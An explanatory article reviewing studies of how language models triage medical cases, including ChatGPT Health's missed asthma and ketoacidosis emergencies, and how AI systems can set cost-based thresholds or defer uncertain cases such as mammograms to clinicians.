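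Each response had to end in one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians decided the correct answers. Half the vignettes had a single correct answer, and the other half had two adjacent answers that the physicians considered acceptable. The supplement that Ramaswamy and colleagues published gives these results for the first half:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
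|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35% | | 65% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | |

The 52% is 33 misses in 64 responses, which covered only two illnesses. Of those misses, 28 were for an asthma attack in a 36-year-old who was still wheezing after using an inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The other illness was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which ChatGPT Health missed in 5 of 16 responses when the vignette included laboratory results and in none of 16 when it didn't.

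Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six illnesses, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. The 52% miss rate therefore applies to two conditions whose urgency depends on how the illness is likely to progress, not to emergencies in general. One of the journal's reviewers made a similar point in the published peer review file, and added that 960 responses are a weaker test than they seem if most of the variations barely change the output.

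The misleading remarks made no significant difference in vignettes with one correct answer, but in borderline vignettes they increased the share of responses that shifted away from the usual advice, from 3.3% to 13.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues present this as a danger when friends or family play symptoms down. The evidence for that danger is weaker than the evidence for an effect, because some of the remarks were false alarms rather than reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 shifts, with or without a remark, were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable.

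The inconsistent appearance of a suicide helpline banner is harder to defend. In one vignette, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also contained normal laboratory results. Those results don't make suicide less likely, so a fixed view of how bad it is to miss an emergency can't explain the difference.

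The prompt also called for a confidence percentage, which averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. Among responses to the same vignette, confidence did not predict which were right, so a user could not have relied on it to spot the missed emergencies.

### Did the exam format cause the failures?

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to the British medical news site Pulse. The prompt told the model to use only the information in the message, and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such instructions matter.

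They first tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own. The models gave the right advice 63.6% of the time under exam conditions and 70.1% of the time with ordinary patient-style messages and free-text answers. In the asthma scenario, the difference was much larger. Three of the models recommended emergency care in 4, 6 and 0 of 25 attempts when they had to choose a letter, but every time when they could answer in prose. The other two, both Claude models, recommended it every time in either format. An early version of the paper concluded that the format, "not model capability", drove the failures.

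Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, and free text no longer helped:

| Message and answer format | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Missed emergencies, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam prompt | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, single-letter answer | 84.4% | 21% |

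All the free-text "misses" advised the patient to get same-day care. The language models that graded the answers had to rate this advice on the four-letter scale, and they scored it as C. Three fifths of the free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient had to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. In a real conversation, the patient could reply and the advice could change.

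The format objection therefore holds only in a weaker form. Format can change the measured miss rate a great deal, but not in a consistent direction, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues have changed their title to "not only model capability". Their 17% also does not refute the 52%, because they did not test ChatGPT Health and used one variant of each vignette instead of 16. On those same four variants, ChatGPT Health had missed one emergency out of four.

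The dispute is partly about which advice should count as correct. A clinician who reviewed 15 of the most contested answers preferred advice within the official range for only six. Wrongly advising same-day care is also much less dangerous than telling someone to wait two days. But Ramaswamy and colleagues hold that no experienced clinician would delay these patients. A benchmark that scored same-day advice as fully correct would also hide any harm from sending someone with a worsening asthma attack to an ordinary clinic.

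In a follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked inside three small open models for the point at which the formats diverge. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity while it processed the patient's description. The classifier separated emergencies from other cases with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00, whichever format followed. The signal was weaker when the model was about to choose its letter. In these models, the format therefore seems to interfere more with turning the assessment into an answer than with assessing the patient. The direction of the effect again varied. Compared with a forced letter, free text improved accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smallest model and reduced it by 10 and 7 points in the other two, though the 7-point drop could be chance.

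### Recovering a cost ratio from a model's decisions

The step from assessment to action is also where a cost ratio belongs. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, argue that much of ChatGPT Health's failure arose there. Their method needs no access to a model's internals:

1. They show the model a vignette and ask for the probability that the patient needs emergency care. The question mentions no costs and no decision.
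2. In a separate conversation, they show it the same vignette and ask whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no.
3. Across all the vignettes, they find the probability at which the model's decisions switch from no to yes. The threshold formula converts that probability into a cost ratio.
4. They repeat the second step with a ratio in the prompt, for example that a missed emergency costs 10 and an unnecessary visit costs 1.
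5. They recover the ratio again and compare it with the one they stated.

Suppose a model estimates six patients' chances of having an emergency at 3%, 8%, 15%, 30%, 60% and 90%, and sends the last three to the emergency department. Its referral threshold lies between 15% and 30%. If the threshold is 20%, the model behaves as if a miss were four times as bad as a needless visit. If the prompt then says a miss is 10 times as bad, the threshold should fall to 1/11, or about 9%, and the model should also send the patient at 15% but not the one at 8%.

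A model's real decisions don't switch cleanly at a single probability, so Yamin and colleagues fit a curve to them and set the threshold at the probability where yes and no are equally likely. A rule that used only the model's own probability and this threshold generally reproduced 80% to 100% of the model's decisions.

The main analysis applied the method to the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study. It excluded 384 responses for which the physicians had accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which left 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies.

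| | Emergencies caught | Non-emergencies sent to the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, published answers | 48% | about 10% |
| Other models, no ratio stated | 94% to 100% | 12% to 28% |

The models' probabilities ranked the cases well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. Yamin and colleagues infer that the models differ much more in their implicit preferences than in diagnostic ability. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that missing an emergency was five or ten times worse than a needless visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals.

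That result is encouraging for efforts to fix the model, but it doesn't fully fit the explanation that the model's threshold is too high. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms. A gain with no extra false alarms suggests that the original decisions made poor use of the model's own assessments. A rough calculation supports this. If the probabilities for emergencies and non-emergencies follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.95 can catch about 85% of emergencies while needlessly referring 10% of the other patients. ChatGPT Health caught 48%, and an overly high threshold can't explain the whole difference.

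Yamin and colleagues note that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false alarm rate, and suggest that it may not weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals by any single consistent ratio. They could not test the product itself, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues used is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its hidden instructions or safeguards. Of the models they tried, GPT-5-mini most closely matched ChatGPT Health's published answers.

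The answer format also differed. ChatGPT Health had four options, and it put every missed emergency in "within 24 to 48 hours". Yamin and colleagues asked for a yes or a no, so that option wasn't available. Given how much the format changed the results for Fraile Navarro and colleagues, some of the difference between the table's two rows may come from the question rather than the model.

The high AUCs are also based on the same two illnesses, because all 64 emergencies are asthma or ketoacidosis cases. In a second analysis of 1,248 cases, Yamin and colleagues added the textbook emergencies and counted the borderline cases as emergencies too, for a total of 640 emergencies. In this analysis, the models with high reasoning had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94. These are still good, but they mean that more errors could come from misjudging the patient.

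Another comparison suggests that skill can matter more than the threshold. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer chatbots on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. If the three differed only in how they weighed missed emergencies against needless referrals, the one with the fewest misses should have raised the most false alarms. Instead, ChatGPT-5.5 gave overly urgent advice least often, on 5% of all the questions against 7% for each of the others, although that difference is small enough to be chance.

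### Why one study finds 65% false alarms and another 10%

Ramaswamy and colleagues report that ChatGPT Health was too cautious with 65% of non-urgent cases, while Yamin and colleagues put its false alarm rate at about 10%. Both figures describe the same responses. The first is the share of patients who could have stayed at home but got more urgent advice than that, usually to see a doctor. The second is the share of all non-emergency patients whom ChatGPT Health sent to the emergency department. The supplement makes it possible to rebuild both:

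| Correct advice | Responses | More urgent than necessary | Sent to the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 128 | 83 | 0 |
| Home or within weeks | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Within weeks | 128 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Within weeks or within 24 to 48 hours | 64 | 15 | 15 |
| Within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 35 | 35 |
| All non-emergencies | 512 | 134 | 50 or 51 |

The rates of 65% (83 of 128) and about 10% (about 50 of 512) are both correct, but the two errors do different amounts of harm. A needless appointment with a family doctor takes some of the patient's time and money, while a needless emergency visit also takes up a bed and staff that someone else may need. A single weight for false alarms can't represent both. A fuller analysis would weight each kind of error separately, just as the threshold for a repeat scan differs from the threshold for surgery.

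ChatGPT Health was too cautious with mild illness and not cautious enough with two serious conditions. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe this as a tendency towards the middle of the scale. A high threshold for recommending emergency care explains the missed emergencies, but not the advice to see a doctor about a mild sore throat.

### What happens when the prompt states a ratio?

Yamin and colleagues tested six models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families, each with three amounts of step-by-step reasoning. All of them treated a missed emergency as worse than a needless visit when given no ratio for weighing the two errors, but the size of the difference varied considerably between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that reduces the reasoning to save money could therefore change its referral policy without noticing.

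GPT-5-mini was among the models that leaned towards safety, which seems odd if an implicit preference against referrals explains ChatGPT Health's misses. The discrepancy may come from the product's hidden instructions, or from the recovered ratio's reliance on the probabilities the model states. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models were poorly calibrated. If a model refers everyone to whom it gives at least a 10% probability of needing emergency care, it treats a miss as nine times worse than a false alarm, according to its stated probabilities. But if half the patients at 10% really need emergency care, its effective ratio is 1 to 1. The recovered ratio describes how a model acts on its own estimates, and it translates into real missed emergencies only if those estimates are calibrated.

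When the prompt did state a ratio, Yamin and colleagues tried seven, from 1 to 100 up to 100 to 1. The response depended on the model and its settings:

| Model and setting | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning | Followed it closely across most of the range |
| GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning | Followed it |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models without reasoning | Barely moved |
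| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, all settings | Moved in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes |

Giving the models the equivalent probability threshold instead of a ratio produced similar results, so an inability to convert the ratio into a threshold doesn't seem to explain why some models failed to respond.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had less encouraging results. It used the method on four diagnostic tasks, including ones on heart disease and fever in children, with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All the models did poorly at adopting a ratio specified in the prompt and at describing the ratio implied by their own decisions, so asking a model how it weighs the two errors can't replace measuring the ratio from its decisions. The later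 study's better results could come from newer models or from an easier task, since the earlier study also let the models decline to decide.

Liu and colleagues found the weakest response of all. They gave four open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) the medical measurements of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low. The models were two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and two of Llama 3.1, all older than those in the emergency study, and they answered without reasoning first. With no ratio in the prompt, they labelled as high-risk 88% to 98% of the women who developed diabetes and 51% to 72% of those who did not. These models erred heavily towards false alarms, while ChatGPT Health did the reverse with asthma, so language models evidently have no common default.

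Liu and colleagues then told the models how many times worse one error was than the other, using three phrasings. In their main test, they checked only whether the answers moved in the correct direction. A model should become more likely to answer "high" when a miss goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and less likely when a false alarm goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a miss. Of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing, 2 passed. Both involved larger models and the original phrasing, and both models failed when the researchers reworded the sentence without changing its meaning. In one rewording, a missed diagnosis was a given number of times "more serious than an unnecessary alert". As that number rose, the larger Qwen model became less likely to call a patient high-risk.

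These failures occurred even though the models had the relevant information. Liu and colleagues could recover each woman's risk from the models' internal activity about as accurately as conventional statistical models predict it, and they could also tell which error the prompt had called worse. But the models seldom combined the two correctly. In many cases they seemed to respond to the size of the number regardless of which error it applied to.

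The two studies differ in too many ways for us to tell why their results differ. Liu and colleagues used older models without reasoning, gave them a table of measurements instead of a description of a patient, and asked about risk instead of what to do. They name reasoning models as future work. Yamin and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning or general capability matters, because their smaller models also stopped responding to the ratio when reasoning was off. But they did not test a range of wordings for the same ratio, so nobody knows whether the models that followed it would still do so if a hospital phrased it differently. Together, the studies indicate that some recent models can follow a stated ratio on short written cases, but a hospital can't assume its own model will do so until it has tested that model with the exact prompt and settings it plans to use. Neither study shows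 what happens with real patients, who may leave out symptoms or misapply the advice.

### Setting the threshold outside the model

A model that follows a stated ratio perfectly will still produce the wrong balance of errors if its probabilities are inaccurate. Yamin and colleagues therefore describe an alternative in which the hospital asks the model only for a probability and applies the threshold itself. Clinicians review a sample of local cases, and the hospital picks the threshold that gives the lowest weighted total of missed emergencies and needless referrals on that sample.

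Suppose, in an invented example, that clinicians review 200 cases, of which 20 are emergencies:

| Threshold applied to the model's probability | Missed emergencies | Needless referrals | Total cost if a miss is 5 times worse | Total cost if a miss is 10 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 1 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| 30% | 4 | 12 | 32 | 52 |

If a missed emergency is 5 times as bad as a needless referral, the hospital should use the 30% threshold, although the formula for a calibrated model would give 17%. If it is 10 times as bad, the hospital should use the 10% threshold. This method compensates for miscalibration without correcting the probabilities, provided that the model still ranks patients well by risk.

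Yamin and colleagues say that a "modest sample" of cases would be enough, but with only 20 emergencies, one patient can affect the choice of threshold. If the 10% threshold had missed two emergencies instead of one, its weighted error total, with each missed emergency counted as 10 needless referrals, would rise from 40 to 50, the same as for the 5% threshold. The threshold also needs to be reset whenever the relationship between the model's probabilities and the outcomes changes, as it might with a new model version or a different mix of patients.

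The clinicians also have to agree on what counts as an emergency before they review any cases. In Yamin and colleagues' data, 11% of cases were emergencies under the narrow definition and 51% under the broad one. The broad analysis counted 384 borderline responses as emergencies, while the narrow analysis excluded them. If a patient could safely wait until tomorrow to see a doctor, one hospital could count sending them to emergency care as a needless referral, while another could count not sending them as a missed emergency. The two hospitals can therefore need very different thresholds for the same model, even if they give missed emergencies the same weight relative to needless referrals.

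## When should the AI abstain and hand the case to a person?

If a hospital applies a single threshold to an AI's probabilities, every patient gets a yes or a no, even when the probability is very close to the threshold. The hospital can instead let the AI defer, which means abstaining on some cases and passing them to a named person or process. The recipient matters because if nobody picks up the case, abstaining has the same effect as a negative finding.

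### Two thresholds instead of one

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, assuming that all errors are equally serious. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) sets out a version of Chow's rule for cases where some errors are more serious than others.

Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative, C_FP the cost of a false positive, and d the cost of having a person decide. For a patient whose probability of disease is p, the expected costs are:

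- dismissing the case: p × C_FN
- intervening: (1 − p) × C_FP
- deferring: d

Let p be the probability that the case needs intervention, d the loss from deferring to a person, C_FN the loss from missing a case that needs intervention, and C_FP the loss from intervening unnecessarily. The AI should defer when p is between d / C_FN and 1 − d / C_FP. Below that range, dismissing the case has a lower expected loss than deferring, and above it, intervening does.

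Suppose a miss has a loss of 20, a false alarm a loss of 1 and a review a loss of 0.2. The AI should then dismiss cases where the probability that intervention is needed is below 1% (0.2 / 20), intervene when it is above 80% (1 − 0.2 / 1), and hand the cases in between to a person.

| Probability of disease | Cost of dismissing | Cost of intervening | Cost of deferring | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
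| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.20 | Dismiss |
| 3% | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.20 | Defer |
| 50% | 10.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Defer |
| 90% | 18.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Intervene |

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the thresholds for a case in which either error carries a penalty of 1 and deferral carries a penalty of 0.2. The AI answers no below 20%, answers yes above 80%, and hands anything in between to a person. Making a miss 20 times worse lowers the first threshold to 1% and leaves the second at 80%, so the patients at 3% and 50% both go to a person. Without deferral, there would be a single threshold of 4.8%, and the AI would dismiss the patient at 3% and intervene on the patient at 50%.

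The AI should always decide by itself if asking a person to review the case carries an expected loss above 0.95. At a probability of 4.8%, dismissing and intervening both have an expected loss of 0.95, and at every other probability the better of the two has a lower one. Hu gives the general limit as C_FN × C_FP / (C_FN + C_FP), where C_FN and C_FP are the losses from a false negative and a false positive.

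The rule also assumes that the reviewer is always right, since d covers only the cost of the review. Real reviewers make mistakes, so a reviewer is like a medical test with its own sensitivity and specificity, and Pauker and Kassirer's two formulas for deciding when to test also apply.

Waiting for the reviewer may also harm ill patients but not healthy ones. Hu's general version allows for this by giving deferral a different penalty in each group. The table shows how much these two complications matter, using the same penalties as before.

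| Reviewer | Dismiss below | Intervene above |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, no harm from waiting | 1% | 80% |
| 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity | 1.7% | 24% |
| Always right, but waiting costs an ill patient 5 | 1.3% | 13% |

The upper threshold falls sharply when the reviewer makes mistakes or takes time to respond. At a 50% probability of disease, a reviewer who misses one ill patient in ten causes more harm than they prevent by catching false alarms. Delay matters more in emergencies, so an AI that handles them should defer much less often than one that reads screening scans, unless the reviewer can answer within minutes.

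### Risk and coverage

An advisor's coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a finding. Its risk here is the share of those findings that are wrong. Reducing coverage normally reduces risk, because the AI first defers the cases it is least sure of. Suppose an AI misreads 80 of 1,000 scans. If it hands the 300 it is least sure of to a person, and those include 60 of its errors, its risk falls from 8% to 2.9% (20 of 700). An AI judged only on risk would therefore do best by deferring almost every case.

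Doctors still have to read the other 300 scans. If they misread 30, the total falls from 80 errors to 50. If they misread 60, the total stays at 80, even though the hospital has paid for 300 readings.

Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, counted both kinds of error using ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients in eight countries. About 14 doctors had assessed each patient. Like the AI, the doctors made more errors on the patients the AI was unsure about, though fewer than the AI did. Combining the AI and doctors gave better results than using either alone, but sending too many patients to doctors made the results worse. The best share to defer was 5% with one uncertainty method and 40% with another.

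On ultrasound machines not in the training data, the combination scored about 4% higher than either doctors or AI alone on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. It also took 75% less of the doctors' time. But a hospital would have to choose its threshold in advance, and Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar cases may not work at a new hospital or with a new machine.

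### Learning which cases to defer

An AI's uncertainty indicates where the AI is weak, but not whether a doctor would do better. Learning to defer addresses this by training a separate program, called a router, on past cases that both the AI and a person have answered. The router sends a case to a person when the expected improvement is large enough to justify involving one.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues used a simple form of this approach for an AI that detects animals in wildlife photos. They searched for the range of AI scores at which handing photos to people would give the highest overall accuracy, with a limit on how many photos people would see. People alone were right 96.1% of the time and the AI alone 97.2%, but choosing perfectly between them for each photo would have reached 99.4%. Google DeepMind's CoDoC (2023)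 applied a similar idea to mammograms and to chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

Researchers have mostly tested these methods with simulated doctors. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI help. AI alone was 92.0% accurate, unaided radiologists 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A router that sent each case to either the AI or an unaided radiologist was also 92.0% accurate. When the router could also choose a radiologist with AI help, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

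This improvement probably reflects differences between diseases more than differences between patients. The router did just as well when its only input was the name of the disease. In that case, it must have assigned each of the 14 conditions to whichever reader was best at it, regardless of the patient. A hospital could do the same without estimating uncertainty case by case. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the readings of up to ten radiologists into one, so their "radiologist" represented a group rather than one person. And accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so a router trained for accuracy would need retraining for a hospital that considers misses worse.

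### What does a conformal guarantee cover?

Conformal prediction sets the thresholds from a chosen error rate instead of from costs. The AI outputs a set of labels, which can be "disease", "no disease", both or, occasionally, neither. With a 90% target, the method works as follows:

1. The hospital collects calibration cases whose correct labels it knows, and notes the probability that the AI gave to the correct label in each.
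2. It finds the cutoff that 90% of those probabilities reach, with a small correction for the number of cases.
3. For each new patient, the set contains every label whose probability reaches the cutoff.

On average, at least 90% of the sets will then contain the correct label, however poor the AI is, provided that new patients come from the same population as the calibration cases. A poor AI will produce more sets that contain both labels, and a person has to decide those cases.

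The guarantee is an average over everyone, so it may not hold for people who have the disease. If 20 of 1,000 people are ill, a system that outputs "no disease" for all 1,000 is right 98% of the time, so it meets the 90% target even though it misses all 20 ill people.

In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested conformal methods with seven kinds of model on 15 datasets, including medical records, card fraud and truck failures. When set to include the correct label in 90% of cases, the ordinary method did so for an average of only 30.5% of cases in the rarer class. A variant that calculates a separate cutoff for each label raised this to 92.2%.

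With two labels, that variant amounts to another three-zone rule. It sets the lower threshold so that at most about 10% of ill people fall below it, and the upper threshold so that at most about 10% of healthy people fall above it. Cases in between go to a person. If 20 of 1,000 people are ill, this 90% guarantee allows two misses and 98 false alarms. With that many false alarms, even if all 20 ill people were flagged, about five in six flags would be wrong.

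Protecting the rare cases also means sending more cases to a person. The share sent rose from 12.5% with the ordinary method to 38.3% with separate cutoffs, and to 71.9% with a version that also accounted for costs. Singh and colleagues report that this last version still cost less overall. With a miss costing 10, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5, it cost 0.313 per case, compared with 0.510 for a single threshold based on the same costs.

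That saving is doubtful, because other figures in the same paper imply that deferral has the higher cost. A summary table lists a cost of 0.340 for the single threshold and 0.021 for the deferral method. The 0.021 can't include the reviews, because the method deferred 71.9% of cases and each review costs 0.5. Including them raises the cost to 0.38, which is higher than the single threshold's.

Singh and colleagues also calculate that a review can be worth as much as 4.35 when a miss costs 50. But if a false alarm costs only 1, the hospital would do better to intervene on every deferred patient than to pay 4.35 per review. The finding that separate cutoffs protect rare cases is much better supported than the estimates of savings.

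Reviewers also have limited time. If a hospital scans 200 people a day and the AI defers 38% of them, 76 need a review. Two doctors who can each review 30 a day would leave another 16 people waiting every day. Singh and colleagues suggest relaxing the error target when this happens, which shortens the queue but means more mistakes in the cases the AI decides alone.

### Mammograms that AI reads alone

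In the Dutch breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could take over some of this work. The study used 41,471 past exams of 15,524 women, with two years of follow-up to identify cancers that screening had missed.

*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* describes a system in which an AI marked suspicious regions, scored each exam from 1 to 100 for the chance of cancer, and estimated its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty was above a threshold, two radiologists read the exam. Otherwise, the AI's score alone determined whether to recall the woman for more tests. Verboom and colleagues chose the thresholds on half the exams and tested them on the other half.

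The researchers tried eight measures of uncertainty. Some used the variation in the AI's answers when it ran repeatedly with random parts switched off, and others used only the probability it gave. Three let the AI take over some exams without worsening the results. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest at a probability of 50% and falls towards zero near 0% and 100%, so the AI acted alone when the average probability for that region was close to either extreme.

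| Strategy | Exams that radiologists read | Cancers found per 1,000 exams | Recalls per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists for every exam | 100% | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| AI alone when confident, otherwise two radiologists | 61.9% | 6.6 | 23.7 |
| AI alone for every exam | 0% | Similar | 52.8 |
| Two radiologists for the highest AI scores only | 91.1% | Similar | Similar |

Letting the AI decide alone when it was confident reduced the number of exams radiologists had to read by 38%, with no significant change in cancers found or women recalled. Using AI for every exam would have more than doubled recalls. Selecting exams by score alone, without uncertainty, would have saved radiologists only 9% of their readings.

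The AI performed better when it was confident, with an AUC of 0.96 on those exams and 0.87 on the rest. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the only screen-detected cancer that the AI would have confidently dismissed. The patient, aged 52, had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that does not always become dangerous. One of the two radiologists had also judged her mammogram normal.

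These results are promising, but they come from one screening unit and one manufacturer's mammography machines. The time saved may be less than 38%, because the exams left for radiologists are probably harder to read. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was unsure about. The uncertainty measure covered only the regions the AI marked, so it could not capture uncertainty about a tumour the AI had failed to mark. The radiologists had read these exams years earlier, so the study couldn't show how they would behave if they received only the uncertain ones.

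The AI alone would have been responsible for 19% of recalls. In AJMC's *Uncertainty Metrics in AI-Assisted Mammograms Screenings* (2025), Verboom says this would make it harder to explain to a woman why she had been recalled, and suggests that a radiologist review those exams. That seems well worth doing, since it would add fewer than five exams per 1,000 to the radiologists' work, and a person would check the AI's decision before any further tests. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and AI scores determined whether a second radiologist read it too.

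A newer system keeps the radiologist in charge of every exam and uses the AI's uncertainty to advise them on when to rely on its predictions. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the system, which was presented at the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 conference. The system places each AI prediction in one of three zones. Positive predictions are reliable in the rule-in zone, and negative predictions are reliable in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

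Radiologists found 95% of cancers with this system, compared with 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% unaided. When they judged a mammogram clear, they were right 94.6%, 71.1% and 66.4% of the time respectively. A third of the women whom unaided radiologists cleared therefore had cancer, so the test must have included far more cancers than ordinary screening does. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly between the three. Sensitivity rarely rises by 33 points without a clear change in AUC, so the study may have been small, or radiologists may have become readier to recall women. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger studies are needed.

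### Who waits, and who gets no review

Some groups of patients get uncertain results more often than others. In the Dutch study, these were younger women and women with dense breasts. Deferral would not have left them worse off, because two radiologists would still have read their exams, as before. But if deferral meant another appointment, a longer wait or a biopsy, it would burden these women more than others. A single uncertainty threshold would probably also defer more of the Black patients in the chemotherapy study that Riley and colleagues cite, because the predictions for them were less certain.

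Making the AI answer more often for these groups could replace their longer waits with more errors. It would be better to reduce the uncertainty by collecting more data on them, or to speed up the review. A hospital needs to track deferrals, waiting times and errors separately for each group, since an overall coverage figure can't show differences between groups.

A more dangerous failure occurs when the AI should defer but doesn't. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove et al., 2026) quotes an interview with a Belgian radiologist who complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". An uncertainty threshold only partly solves this problem, because an AI can assign high confidence to a kind of case that was absent from its training data.

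The three-zone rule relies only on the AI's probability, so it can send a patient to an intervention when that probability is wrong. An AI might give a 97% chance of cancer to a nodule left by a regional fungal infection, the earlier example of a gap in a model's knowledge. Because 97% is above the 80% threshold used earlier, the rule would send the patient straight to an intervention.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. The first covers ambiguous cases and the second covers gaps in the model's knowledge, the two sources of uncertainty described earlier. A hospital needs both, because a rule that abstains only at middling probabilities will miss the fungal nodule.

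Conformal prediction does not fill this gap. Singh and colleagues treat an empty set of labels as a sign of an unusual case, but with two labels the probabilities add up to 100%, so the set can be empty only when neither probability is high. The fungal nodule would get the single label "cancer". Conformal prediction's guarantee doesn't help either, because it applies only if new patients resemble the calibration cases.

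### What should the person see?

Many evaluations of deferral assume that doctors treat a deferred case as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination of these was responsible, and chose treatments.

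The clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the next six, half of the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. The others saw only some of them, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. The results below are for the conditions where the AI's prediction was mostly wrong:

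| | No AI | All AI predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought needless treatment back to its level without AI. But clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions, and more than they had without AI. Total errors did fall compared with showing the wrong predictions, so *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) overstates the result when it cites this study as evidence that deferral shifts errors instead of removing them.

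This change in reviewers' behavior can make deferral pointless when misses are much worse than false alarms. With the earlier penalties of 20 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for a review, these clinicians' error rates without AI would justify deferring cases with a predicted probability between about 4% and 6%. With their error rates after the AI deferred, deferral would not be justified at any probability. The penalties and the mix of patients are artificial, and the clinicians' error rates were high because the cases were difficult.

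Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. The predictions still shown may instead have drawn attention away from the missing ones. Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools, but by only 2 points among those who had. Experience with the tools may help, although the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people.

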